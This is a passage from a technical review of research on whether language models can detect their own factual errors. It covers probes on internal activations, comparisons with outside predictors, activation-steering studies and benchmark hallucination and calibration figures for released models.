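$$A_{\text{model}} \approx A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{encoder}}$$

For ParaRel, the difference is 0.062 with the same subjects and 0.128 with new ones. They conclude that a probe uses more information about the model when the shortcuts are weaker. Their other results support this less well. The paper reports a difference of 0.085 for the full Mintaka test, but its AUROCs give 0.104, only slightly below the 0.112 after the shortcuts are reduced. On Explain, reducing the shortcuts lowers the difference from 0.153 to 0.067.

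The subtraction also assumes that the two sources of information add up, and AUROCs generally don't. It is harder to raise an AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 than from 0.50 to 0.56. Signal detection theory offers an alternative. If the two kinds of evidence are independent and each follows a bell curve among right answers and among wrong ones, then the squares of the transformed scores add up:

$$z(A_{\text{probe}})^2 = z(A_{\text{encoder}})^2 + z(A_{\text{model}})^2$$

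For ParaRel with the same subjects, $z$ (the function in the formula for $d'$) is 0.94 for the encoder and 1.21 for the probe. The evidence about the model would then have an AUROC of about 0.78 on its own. With new subjects, the same calculation gives 0.69, so the alternative implies that the model's contribution shrank, whereas the subtraction implies that it doubled.

It is doubtful, too, that the two sources are independent, since a model's state partly reflects the subject of the question. If they overlap, the subtraction counts the shared part as knowledge of the question and underestimates the model's part. But the encoder may also miss facts that any well-read outsider would know, such as which of two politicians is more famous. The subtraction then counts the model's knowledge of those facts as self-knowledge. Comparing the encoder with the probe provides good evidence that shortcuts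 inflate scores, but it can't establish how much self-knowledge is left.

### Another language model as the outsider

A language model of similar ability is a fairer outsider for this comparison. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two tuned models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, each to predict its own and the other's success on MMLU. The predictor received the question, with or without the other model's answer. They measured its confidence with P(True), rewording the prompt to ask about a future answer when the answer was hidden.

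| Predictor | Model that answers | AUROC, answer hidden | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When the answer was visible, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. Qwen was also better at judging Llama's answers than its own, which makes sense if a model tends to accept its own misconceptions.

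When the answer is hidden, knowing the right one helps less, so this is the closer test of self-knowledge. The paper emphasises that Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would do as well. The AUROCs are more informative, averaging 0.755 when the models predict themselves and 0.743 when they predict each other. Two smaller pairs in the appendix show differences of 0.009 and 0.005 in the same direction. Self-prediction may have a slight advantage, but it is small enough to be chance and too small to matter to a user.

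Training could also hide self-knowledge that a model had beforehand. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared five smaller tuned models without further training, and the stronger models were again generally better judges. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, though it judged its own less well than the others'.

They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, and eight other copies on the graded answers of one model each. On MMLU, the general copy had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.825 for the specialised copies. It even predicted Qwen3-8B's errors better than the copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers (0.867 against 0.835). The general copy had eight times as many training examples as any specialised copy, so this doesn't mean that other models' answers are better training data than a model's own. But other models' answers are evidently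 a good substitute. For Phi-3-mini, whose answers were not in its training data, the general copy reached 0.876, while a copy trained on Phi-3-mini's answers reached 0.853.

These predictors also read the answer, so they can check it against their own knowledge, much as the Mistral model that Kapoor and colleagues trained could judge Llama 2's answers. Their success shows that finding errors doesn't require self-knowledge, but it leaves open whether a model has any.

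### Questions on which models disagree

Models tend to fail on the same questions, so it is harder to interpret a result in which an outsider predicts a model's errors as well as the model itself does. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested three tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B). They trained probes on each model's activations at the end of a question to predict either that model's success or another's. On full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

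Suppose Gemma has a private signal that it is about to recall a fact correctly. Llama usually recalls the same facts correctly, so a probe on Gemma can use this signal to predict Llama's success too. Probes on Gemma and Llama would then predict Llama's success equally well, even if Llama had a private signal of its own.

To get around this, Ashuach and colleagues kept the same probes but scored them only on questions that exactly one of the two models got right. In the main analysis, a model's own activations now predicted its success significantly better than the other model's did in all nine combinations of model and factual test. When the researchers added the larger Qwen3-32B as another outsider, seven of the nine differences remained statistically significant. A model's own activations had no such advantage in mathematics. The researchers suggest that success in mathematics depends on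 the structure of the problem, which any model can detect, while recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored.

The advantage is real but very small. The paper reports it as about 5% of the gap between the outsider's AUROC and a perfect score. With Qwen3-32B included, the difference in AUROC was 0.015 to 0.034. The published differences and percentages imply that, on these questions, the models' own activations had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 averaged over layers, and 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layers.

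Choosing only disagreements also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. On these questions, Gemma is right exactly when Llama is wrong, so any private sign in Gemma's activations of whether its own answer is right gives the wrong prediction for Llama. Part of the gap may therefore arise because this signal misleads the outsider's probe, rather than because the insider's activations contain extra information. Since every model took both roles, the result is still evidence that models have some private information about factual recall.

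This is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' results, because a small private signal that matters mainly on the one-fifth of questions where models disagree would hardly change the AUROC of a whole test. Much of the information the probes used was also public. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, the probes kept a substantial part of their performance on the factual tests and on one of the two mathematics tests.

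### What would count as introspection

Introspection usually means direct access to one's own mental states. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a practical requirement for introspection in AI. The process must give more reliable information about the system's internal states than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less. They compare a model that fails this requirement to a patient who learns of a fever by reading a thermometer, as anyone else in the room could.

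In one study, four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their sampling temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. Their judgments were no more accurate than chance, and no more accurate than those of other models that saw the same text.

Measuring agreement among ten samples doesn't meet the requirement, because an outsider can draw the same ten samples just as easily. A model that states its confidence after a single answer, like the one Steyvers and colleagues trained, might meet it. The model would have to predict its own accuracy better than an equally large outside model with the same training data.

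A model's stated confidence reveals its uncertainty only if it reflects the model's own probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 open models, both base and tuned. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English and compared its reply with the probabilities it gave the two sentences. They did the same for the next word in a text. A model's replies predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model trained from a different random start. On the grammar questions, the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The tasks did not involve factual errors, but the result is a reason to doubt that a model's stated confidence reflects its probabilities.

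Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, examine an experiment closer to factual knowledge. Models were given a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and had to predict from solved examples how strongly their activations represented the stored fact and the false one, on a three-level scale. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers given only two of the names involved, such as "Paris" and "Rome", in the form they take before the network processes them. The classifiers matched or beat the models. For the strength of the stored fact, the better classifier had an accuracy of 0.57 against Gemma-3-27B's 0.48, and 0.50 against Llama-3-70B's 0.46. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on how common the names are.

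Singh and colleagues also argue that access to private information is not enough for introspection in the strong sense, which requires a system to represent its own processing, for example that it produced an answer by guessing. Binder and colleagues had earlier found that fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did. Such a model might work out its answer internally and read off the property it was asked to predict, which Singh and colleagues don't count as strong introspection. This distinction matters for theories of mind, but less for detecting errors. A model that works out an answer and registers how strongly it favours that answer has useful information that a predictor that sees only the question lacks.

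Fine-tuned models can sometimes report facts about themselves that no outsider could guess from the question. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between products using randomly generated preferences, in an experiment that Singh and colleagues call the most carefully controlled positive result. The preferences the model later described correlated at 0.54 with those that drove its choices. But these were lasting preferences, and the result does not show that a model can tell whether a particular answer is right.

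Other recent studies of behaviour found no privileged access. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would do things such as give in to pushback. These predictions correlated with the models' actual behaviour at 0.24, and predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data about their own behaviour and about each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a model explaining itself, and concluded that general ability mattered at least as much.

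### The value of knowing one's weak subjects

Knowing one's weak subjects is arguably a form of self-knowledge. A model that assigns 30% confidence to its history answers has learned something true about itself, even if it learned this as an observer would, which Yax and colleagues call third-person knowledge. This knowledge is also useful for finding errors. In the two-subject example, checking every history answer would catch 70 of the 80 errors while reviewing only half of the answers. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the confidence comes from the model or from an outsider. At an error rate of 5%, Xiao and colleagues' general predictor allowed a system to answer 30% more questions than Llama3-70B's own confidence did.

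The benefit disappears for someone who asks only about history. All 100 answers have the same confidence, so a user with time to check 30 of them can expect to find 21 errors, as many as by picking at random. Seo and colleagues give the example of a model that is weak in history overall but strong on Abraham Lincoln. A predictor that relies on subject would reject the model's correct answers about Lincoln along with its other history answers. Such a predictor may also fail on subjects missing from the record, as the encoder largely did on ParaRel.

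Scoring each subject separately would show whether a model's confidence offers anything more, but it requires many questions. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) calculated the AUROC of 33 models' confidence within six broad areas of MMLU. The average AUROC differed by up to 0.098 between areas. For a single model, however, the pattern of strong and weak areas was barely reproducible. When the study split the questions in half, the median correlation between the patterns in the two halves was 0.16.

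Confidence based on subject also doesn't help users find errors in a model's strong subjects. In the example, the 10 wrong science answers have the same 90% confidence as the 90 right ones, so a user who checks only the low-confidence answers will miss all 10.

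## What internal activations reveal about errors

A signal must vary with the particular answer to catch errors in subjects a model usually gets right. Token probabilities do, but fine-tuning can make them nearly useless for catching these errors. Some researchers therefore examine the network's internal activations, which might still differ between right and wrong answers even if the output no longer does.

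### How a probe is trained

At each of its 62 layers, Gemma 3 27B represents every token as a list of 5,376 numbers. To train a linear probe, researchers save the list $h$ from one layer and one token of each graded answer, and estimate the probability that the answer is correct as

$$\hat p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the log loss and leaves the model unchanged. Researchers then test the probe on other answers, and often repeat the exercise for many layers and tokens.

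A high AUROC shows that $h$ contains information that correlates with correctness in those data, but it doesn't identify that information. It could be the topic of the question, which a sentence encoder can also detect, or whether the model would label its own answer correct. Suppose a model would, if asked, label 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones as correct. A probe that detected only this label would have an AUROC of 0.80, but it would score the wrong answers the model labels correct as highly as the right answers it labels correct.

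Probe results are also only correlations, so they can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. To test that, researchers have to change the activations while the model runs and see whether its output changes.

### Errors that the output does not show

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for hidden information about errors in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They let four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer freely and found that probes detected errors best at the tokens of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On trivia questions, a probe on the last token of the tuned Mistral-7B's whole response had an AUROC of 0.71, while a probe on the last token of the exact answer reached 0.85. The best score based on token probabilities reached 0.75, and P(True) reached 0.74. A probe on the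 end of the question, before the model had produced any answer, had an AUROC of 0.76, so much of the signal may concern the question.

Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on one of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above 0.5, but they rarely beat the token probabilities, which need no training. The test was lenient, since the researchers counted a probe that ranked the answers backwards as a success. Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. There seems to be no single internal sign of error that works for every task.

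The researchers also used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the tuned Mistral-7B answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the right answer, once. On questions where the model mostly gave a wrong answer but sometimes the right one, choosing by probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some cases. Part of this gain comes from selecting questions whose usual answer was wrong, since any method that sometimes picks another answer will do better on them. But accuracy also rose on all three full tests, which suggests that the activations do help to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, although all of these results are correlations.

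### Confident errors resemble right answers

Activations might mainly reveal whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether what it recalls is true, as Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* A model that has no information about a person has to guess a birthplace. But a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, instead of Honolulu, draws on a strong learned link between Obama and Chicago, just as it would draw on a learned link to give the right answer.

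The researchers had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 complete 12,293 factual statements. For each wrong completion, they blocked attention to the subject's name, so that later tokens could no longer draw on it, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error "associated", meaning that it relied on learned links to the subject, if the probabilities changed more than the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama produced 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

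| AUROC for Llama-3-8B | Right answers against associated errors | Right answers against unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probes detected unassociated errors well, but so did the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, which anyone can look up without access to the model. Associated errors were much harder to detect, and the answer's probability did not help at all. Associated errors made up 16% of all errors, but about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects, which people are presumably more likely to ask about.

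Cheang and colleagues also changed activations directly. Corrupting activations at the subject's name or at the last token affected right answers and associated errors similarly, and unassociated errors much less. Blocking attention also had similar effects on right answers and associated errors, but this is less informative because the researchers had used it to define the groups, as they acknowledge. An AUROC of 0.69 is still above chance, so associated errors and right answers overlap heavily but not completely.

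The overlap also limited what fine-tuning could achieve. The researchers trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions it had got wrong while still answering 1,000 it had got right. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, slightly less than the 29.5% it refused of questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that had led to them only to 33%.

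In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for internal features that respond to errors but not to uncertainty. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. On half of the MMLU test questions, they called an answer confident if the entropy of the four option probabilities was in the lowest quarter, and uncertain if it was in the highest. They then compared how active each feature was in different groups of answers.

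| Type of feature | More active on | Number in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | Uncertain right answers than confident right ones | 700 |
| Incorrectness only | Confident wrong answers than confident right ones | 255 |
| Both | Both of the above | 102 |

The incorrectness-only features, the ones that might expose confident errors, predicted correctness barely better than chance at every layer. Three mixed features had an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 of output entropy, so a system could have used output entropy instead without predicting correctness any less well.

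The researchers also set features to zero while the model answered. Removing the most important uncertainty feature this way cut accuracy by 10 points, while removing single incorrectness features changed it by an average of −0.03 points. Removing 55 mixed features at once raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and lowered average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205. Patel and colleagues count this as an improvement in output quality, but it would be bad for calibration. The highest option probability is at least $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy, so average confidence was at least 81%, about 18 points above accuracy.

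The incorrectness-only group may also be partly an artefact. The researchers tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, and only 7.5% of the features in this group kept their label when the answers were split at the median entropy instead. The results are weak evidence that correctness has separate features, and better evidence that the features useful for detecting errors also track uncertainty and so would be little help when the model is confidently wrong.

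### When correctness and self-judgement disagree

A model usually endorses its right answers and rejects its wrong ones, so a probe could learn to track either correctness or the model's judgement. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates the two by testing probes on answers the model misjudges.

Lu tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,549 mathematics problems, mostly school arithmetic, and 17,856 film questions of the form "Who acted as [character] in the movie [movie]?" Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept the questions that had at least one right and one wrong answer, drew one of each, and asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu then kept only the pairs in which the probability of "Yes" for each answer was at least 70% or at most 30%. Sorting the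 answers by whether they were right and whether the model believed them gives four groups, and $\mu$ stands for the average activation in each.

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | $\mu_A$ | $\mu_B$ |
| Wrong answer | $\mu_C$ | $\mu_D$ |

Lu took the activations from the last token of the answer, before the model had seen the request for a judgement. To find the self-judgement direction, Lu compared endorsed with rejected answers separately among right and wrong answers, and averaged the two differences. The correctness direction compares right with wrong answers in the same way:

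$$w_{\text{judgement}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\right]$$

$$w_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\right]$$

The two add up to $\mu_A - \mu_D$, the difference between endorsed right answers and rejected wrong ones. A probe trained on cases where correctness and judgement agree would therefore mix them.

An answer's score on a direction is the product $w \cdot h$. Lu computed both directions on one set of questions and tested them on the other, using only endorsed errors and rejected right answers. A self-judgement direction should score the endorsed errors higher, and a correctness direction should score them lower. The table gives the AUROC for each direction's intended ranking, averaged over the middle and later layers.

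| Model | Judgement, maths to films | Correctness, maths to films | Judgement, films to maths | Correctness, films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

In all eight transfers, the self-judgement direction still tracked self-judgement, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.93. The correctness direction always fell below chance, between 0.17 and 0.44, so it tended to score the endorsed errors higher. A simpler direction that Lu computed from right and wrong answers, without any judgements, also scored the endorsed errors higher in all eight transfers. Even without a change of subject, on new questions from the same set, the correctness direction worked only for Llama on mathematics.

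Lu ruled out several other explanations. The gap between the two directions remained after Lu adjusted for answer length and log-probability, and when Lu computed the directions from differences between two answers to the same question. Shuffled labels and random directions did not reproduce the gap. The directions from mathematics and films also behaved much the same way on MMLU and TruthfulQA, although some of those tests included very few rejected right answers.

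Lu chose the sample to study conflicts between a model's judgement and the correctness of an answer, so it does not show how often models endorse errors or reject right answers in ordinary use. For OLMo, only 362 of the 5,549 mathematics questions were kept. Between 25% and 45% of the remaining answers were conflicts, and the test used only those. A probe that fails this test could still catch most errors on ordinary questions, where judgement and correctness usually agree.

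The below-chance scores also don't prove that the activations lack information about correctness. Lu divided the judgements into yes and no, but endorsement also varies in strength. Suppose the average probability of "Yes" is 95% for endorsed right answers, 85% for endorsed errors, 20% for rejected right answers and 10% for rejected errors. Within both the endorsed and rejected groups, right answers would then score 10 points higher than errors, and the correctness direction would include that difference in endorsement. In the test, the probability of "Yes" would be 65 points higher for endorsed errors than for rejected right answers, which could easily outweigh any real signal of correctness. The experiment does establish that a probe's success on a new subject doesn't prove that it detects correctness. The study is correlational, since Lu did not change any activations.

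### Changing the stated confidence from inside

Two studies led by Dharshan Kumaran at Google DeepMind do change the activations, and both argue that models evaluate their own answers. The first, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), examines when a model computes the confidence it states. The researchers mainly tested Google DeepMind's own Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions.

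The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, and then the request for a confidence rating. The activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the request. If changing them alters the rating, the model must have computed something relevant to its confidence before the request.

Steering the activations at the line break, by adding a direction that distinguishes high-confidence from low-confidence cases, raised or lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token before the rating had the most effect at layers 30 to 35, while steering at the token right after the line break had no effect. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages dropped the rating to the lowest category, and restoring only the line break's original activation at one layer brought back part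 of the confidence.

A third experiment copied the line break's activation from one question to another. Activations from low-confidence questions lowered the confidence ratings of high-confidence questions, and activations from high-confidence questions raised the ratings of low-confidence ones. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between questions with similar confidence. This is the strongest evidence that the line break carries information about confidence and not just the content of the answer.

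Blocking attention had smaller effects. With a short prompt, preventing the last token from attending to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for a control token. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information could still reach the last token through the many tokens in between.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the rating merely repeats the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, while a probe on the line break explained 38%. They conclude that the rating reflects a richer evaluation of the answer. The rating clearly reflects more than the token probabilities, but it was no better at finding errors, with an AUROC for correctness of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability.

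### Detecting and correcting errors

In the second study, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same internal signal helps a model notice and fix its mistakes. They had the tuned version of Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, and it got 75.5% right. They then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and let it answer again.

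Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, for a $d'$ of 1.67. About five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong. It changed 97% of the errors it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. About a third of these changes produced a right answer, and overall accuracy rose to 79.2%. Gemma can therefore detect some of its own errors without outside help, but it missed about two thirds of them.

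The researchers interpret it through a theory from neuroscience in which a separate process evaluates a decision after the brain has made it. Token probabilities can sometimes signal an error, since an answer can be the likeliest at 40% and still be more likely wrong than right. The researchers therefore go too far when they argue that token probabilities alone could never reveal an error because a model that always picks the likeliest token gives the chosen answer the highest probability. Their data are better support than this argument. Among wrong answers, log-probability could not predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48), but verbal confidence could (0.74). A probe on the line break reached 0.96, or 0.89 in another of the paper's analyses.

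These AUROCs measure how well a signal predicts the model's verdict on an answer rather than the answer's correctness. For predicting correctness, verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and log-probability had one of 0.76. The probe's near-perfect score fits Lu's finding that activations at the end of an answer predict whether the model will endorse it, but it does not show that the activations identify the errors that Gemma endorses.

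When Gemma had changed a wrong answer, a probe on activations at the line break predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while verbal confidence was near chance at 0.52. For the tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the probe reached 0.77. The activations may contain some information about whether the model knows a better answer, though the signal is weak for Gemma.

Across 1,000 questions, replacing the answer's tokens with averages cut $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break's activation at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, and restoring the answer's last token at layer 15 fully recovered it. The line break is therefore sufficient for most of the effect, but it isn't necessary, since replacing it alone changed $d'$ by at most 0.06. At layer 27, replacing only the answer's last token left a $d'$ of 0.82, while replacing the line break as well left 0.31, so the two positions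 seem to carry overlapping information. Restoring an activation may also bring back the answer's content, which the model could then check again.

Later work from the same group supports a more cautious reading. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models that answer directly and four that reason first. In the models that answer directly, verbal confidence was a much better predictor of whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to verbal confidence changed how often the model abstained. Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence reflects a readiness to commit to an answer, while calibrated log-probabilities are more closely tied to correctness.

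The interventions therefore show that models internally evaluate their answers and that this evaluation influences what they say and do. The evaluation can still be wrong, as it was for about two in three of Gemma's own errors on trivia questions.

### Base and tuned versions of the same model

Of these studies, only the one by Orgad and colleagues reports results for both the base and tuned versions of the same models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. It doesn't discuss the effect of tuning, but its tables allow a comparison. Lu and the second Kumaran study tested only tuned models. Cheang and colleagues and Patel and colleagues probably used base models, because the model names they give lack the label that marks a tuned version.

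| AUROC on trivia questions | Mistral, base | Mistral, tuned | Llama, base | Llama, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from token probabilities | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| P(True), from the exact answer | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Probe on the exact answer | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Probe for repeated errors | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

On these questions, probes of the base models' activations detected errors no better than the models' token probabilities did. After tuning, the probabilities became less informative, while the probes did as well as before. Two other sets of questions that the models answered from memory show the same tendency. Across the three sets, the probe's lead in AUROC over the best probability score ranged from −0.01 to 0.06 in the base models and from 0.04 to 0.10 in the tuned ones, and it was larger after tuning in all six comparisons.

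This is roughly what the log-loss argument predicts for base models and for models tuned on rewards. The last row of the table also fits the argument. It shows how well a probe recognised questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in at least half of 30 samples. Probes on the base models did only a little better than chance, and probes on the tuned models did somewhat better than that.

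The pattern does not hold for every task. On mathematics, the base Mistral's probe already had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for its best probability score, and tuning raised the AUROC of Llama's probabilities from 0.78 to 0.89. The base and tuned versions also received different prompts and gave different answers, so tuning is not the only difference between them. These findings are all correlations, and none of the studies changed the same activations in both a base model and its tuned version. It is therefore unknown whether tuning creates the internal evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues found or only teaches the model to use it.

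## Tests of released systems

Tests of released systems, which are all fine-tuned models, mostly measure how often a model declines to answer and whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. They focus on these behaviors because people who use a commercial assistant cannot train a probe on its activations, and most never see its token probabilities. They see an answer, sometimes with a hedge or a percentage, or a message that the model doesn't know.

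### Wrong answers and refusals

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. It consists of factual questions from more than 40 fields, and the model may reply that it doesn't know. If $W$ is the number of wrong answers and $D$ the number of questions the model declines, its hallucination rate is

$$h = \frac{W}{W + D}$$

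The rate covers only the questions that the model doesn't get right, and is the share of them that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) quotes the rates of five models in June 2026, and *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* (karozieminski) quotes the rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% |
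| GPT-5.5 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28% |

GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and 37% incorrectly, and it declined to answer about 6%. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 86% and declined the rest. About 61% of the answers it gave were correct.

A model with a high hallucination rate may still have confidence levels that help separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because the rate also depends on how confident the model has to be before it answers. Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. Its confidence is high on 40 right answers and 5 wrong ones, medium on 8 right and 15 wrong, and low on 2 right and 30 wrong. Its AUROC is 0.89, but its hallucination rate can still vary widely, since it gives 5 wrong answers if it answers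 only when its confidence is high and 50 if it answers every question.

| The model answers if its confidence is | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Medium or high | 48 | 20 | 32 | 38% |
| High | 40 | 5 | 55 | 8% |

A low hallucination rate is more informative when the model also gets many questions right. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported a rate of 4.2% in November 2026 for a Google model that was still unreleased. This was the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. At that accuracy, a 4.2% rate means that the model answered at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly, and that at least 95% of the answers it gave were right. A model that declined at random could do this only if it knew 95% of all the answers and withheld about half of them, which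 is hard to believe on this benchmark. Gemini 4 Carbon must therefore have had some usable signal of which questions it would get wrong. That signal could be as simple as the obscurity of the names in the question. Nobody has reported how well a predictor that sees only the question would do, so this can't be ruled out.

The 4.2% figure also comes from a revised version of the benchmark, v1.1, so it is not directly comparable with the figures in the table. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones.

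The company now gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in its Intelligence Index, 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. For a model with 50 right answers and 50 refusals on 100 questions, one more right answer would add 0.1 points to its index through accuracy. A wrong answer would raise its hallucination rate from 0 to 2% and lower its index by 0.1 points. Guessing therefore raises this model's expected score only if the guess is more likely right than wrong, whereas under grading that counts only right answers, any guess that might be right raises it.

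A separate Artificial Analysis index includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, with an option to decline. It also checks whether moving or rewording the options changes a model's decision, which measures consistency rather than correctness.

### What developers publish

None of these benchmark figures is a calibration error, and developers rarely publish one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through nine technical reports and system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model. The documents cover GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 3 from Google, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 3. All nine contain results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense offer this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Their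 review predates GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

The researchers point out that most of the benchmarks in these reports already grade each answer as right or wrong, so to fill the gap a developer would only have to record the model's confidence in each answer and add a column to an existing table.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports tests of related behaviour in a section on honesty and hallucinations. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that section, the tests cover false factual claims, hallucinations about the model's input, and resistance to false premises and to pressure from the user. Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly all of them. Anthropic's definition of honesty includes calibration, meaning that the model should express appropriate uncertainty and not guess when its confidence is low. A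 model could meet this behavioural standard fairly well even if the answers it gave with 70% confidence were right 90% of the time.

### Too few errors to rank

Independent researchers have measured the stated confidence of some commercial models. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested five GPT models on one diagnostic choice, between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems caused by depression. Nazzal assembled 45 invented cases from a list of clinical signs. The cases differed in how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis and in whether the evidence was clear, conflicting or incomplete. Each model received every case in three prompt formats and returned a diagnosis, a confidence from 0 to 100, and a yes or no on whether it needed more information. Nine cases deliberately had no right answer, which left 36 cases and 108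 scored choices per model.

The error counts below follow from the accuracies in the paper.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors in 108 choices | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 6 | 0.919 |
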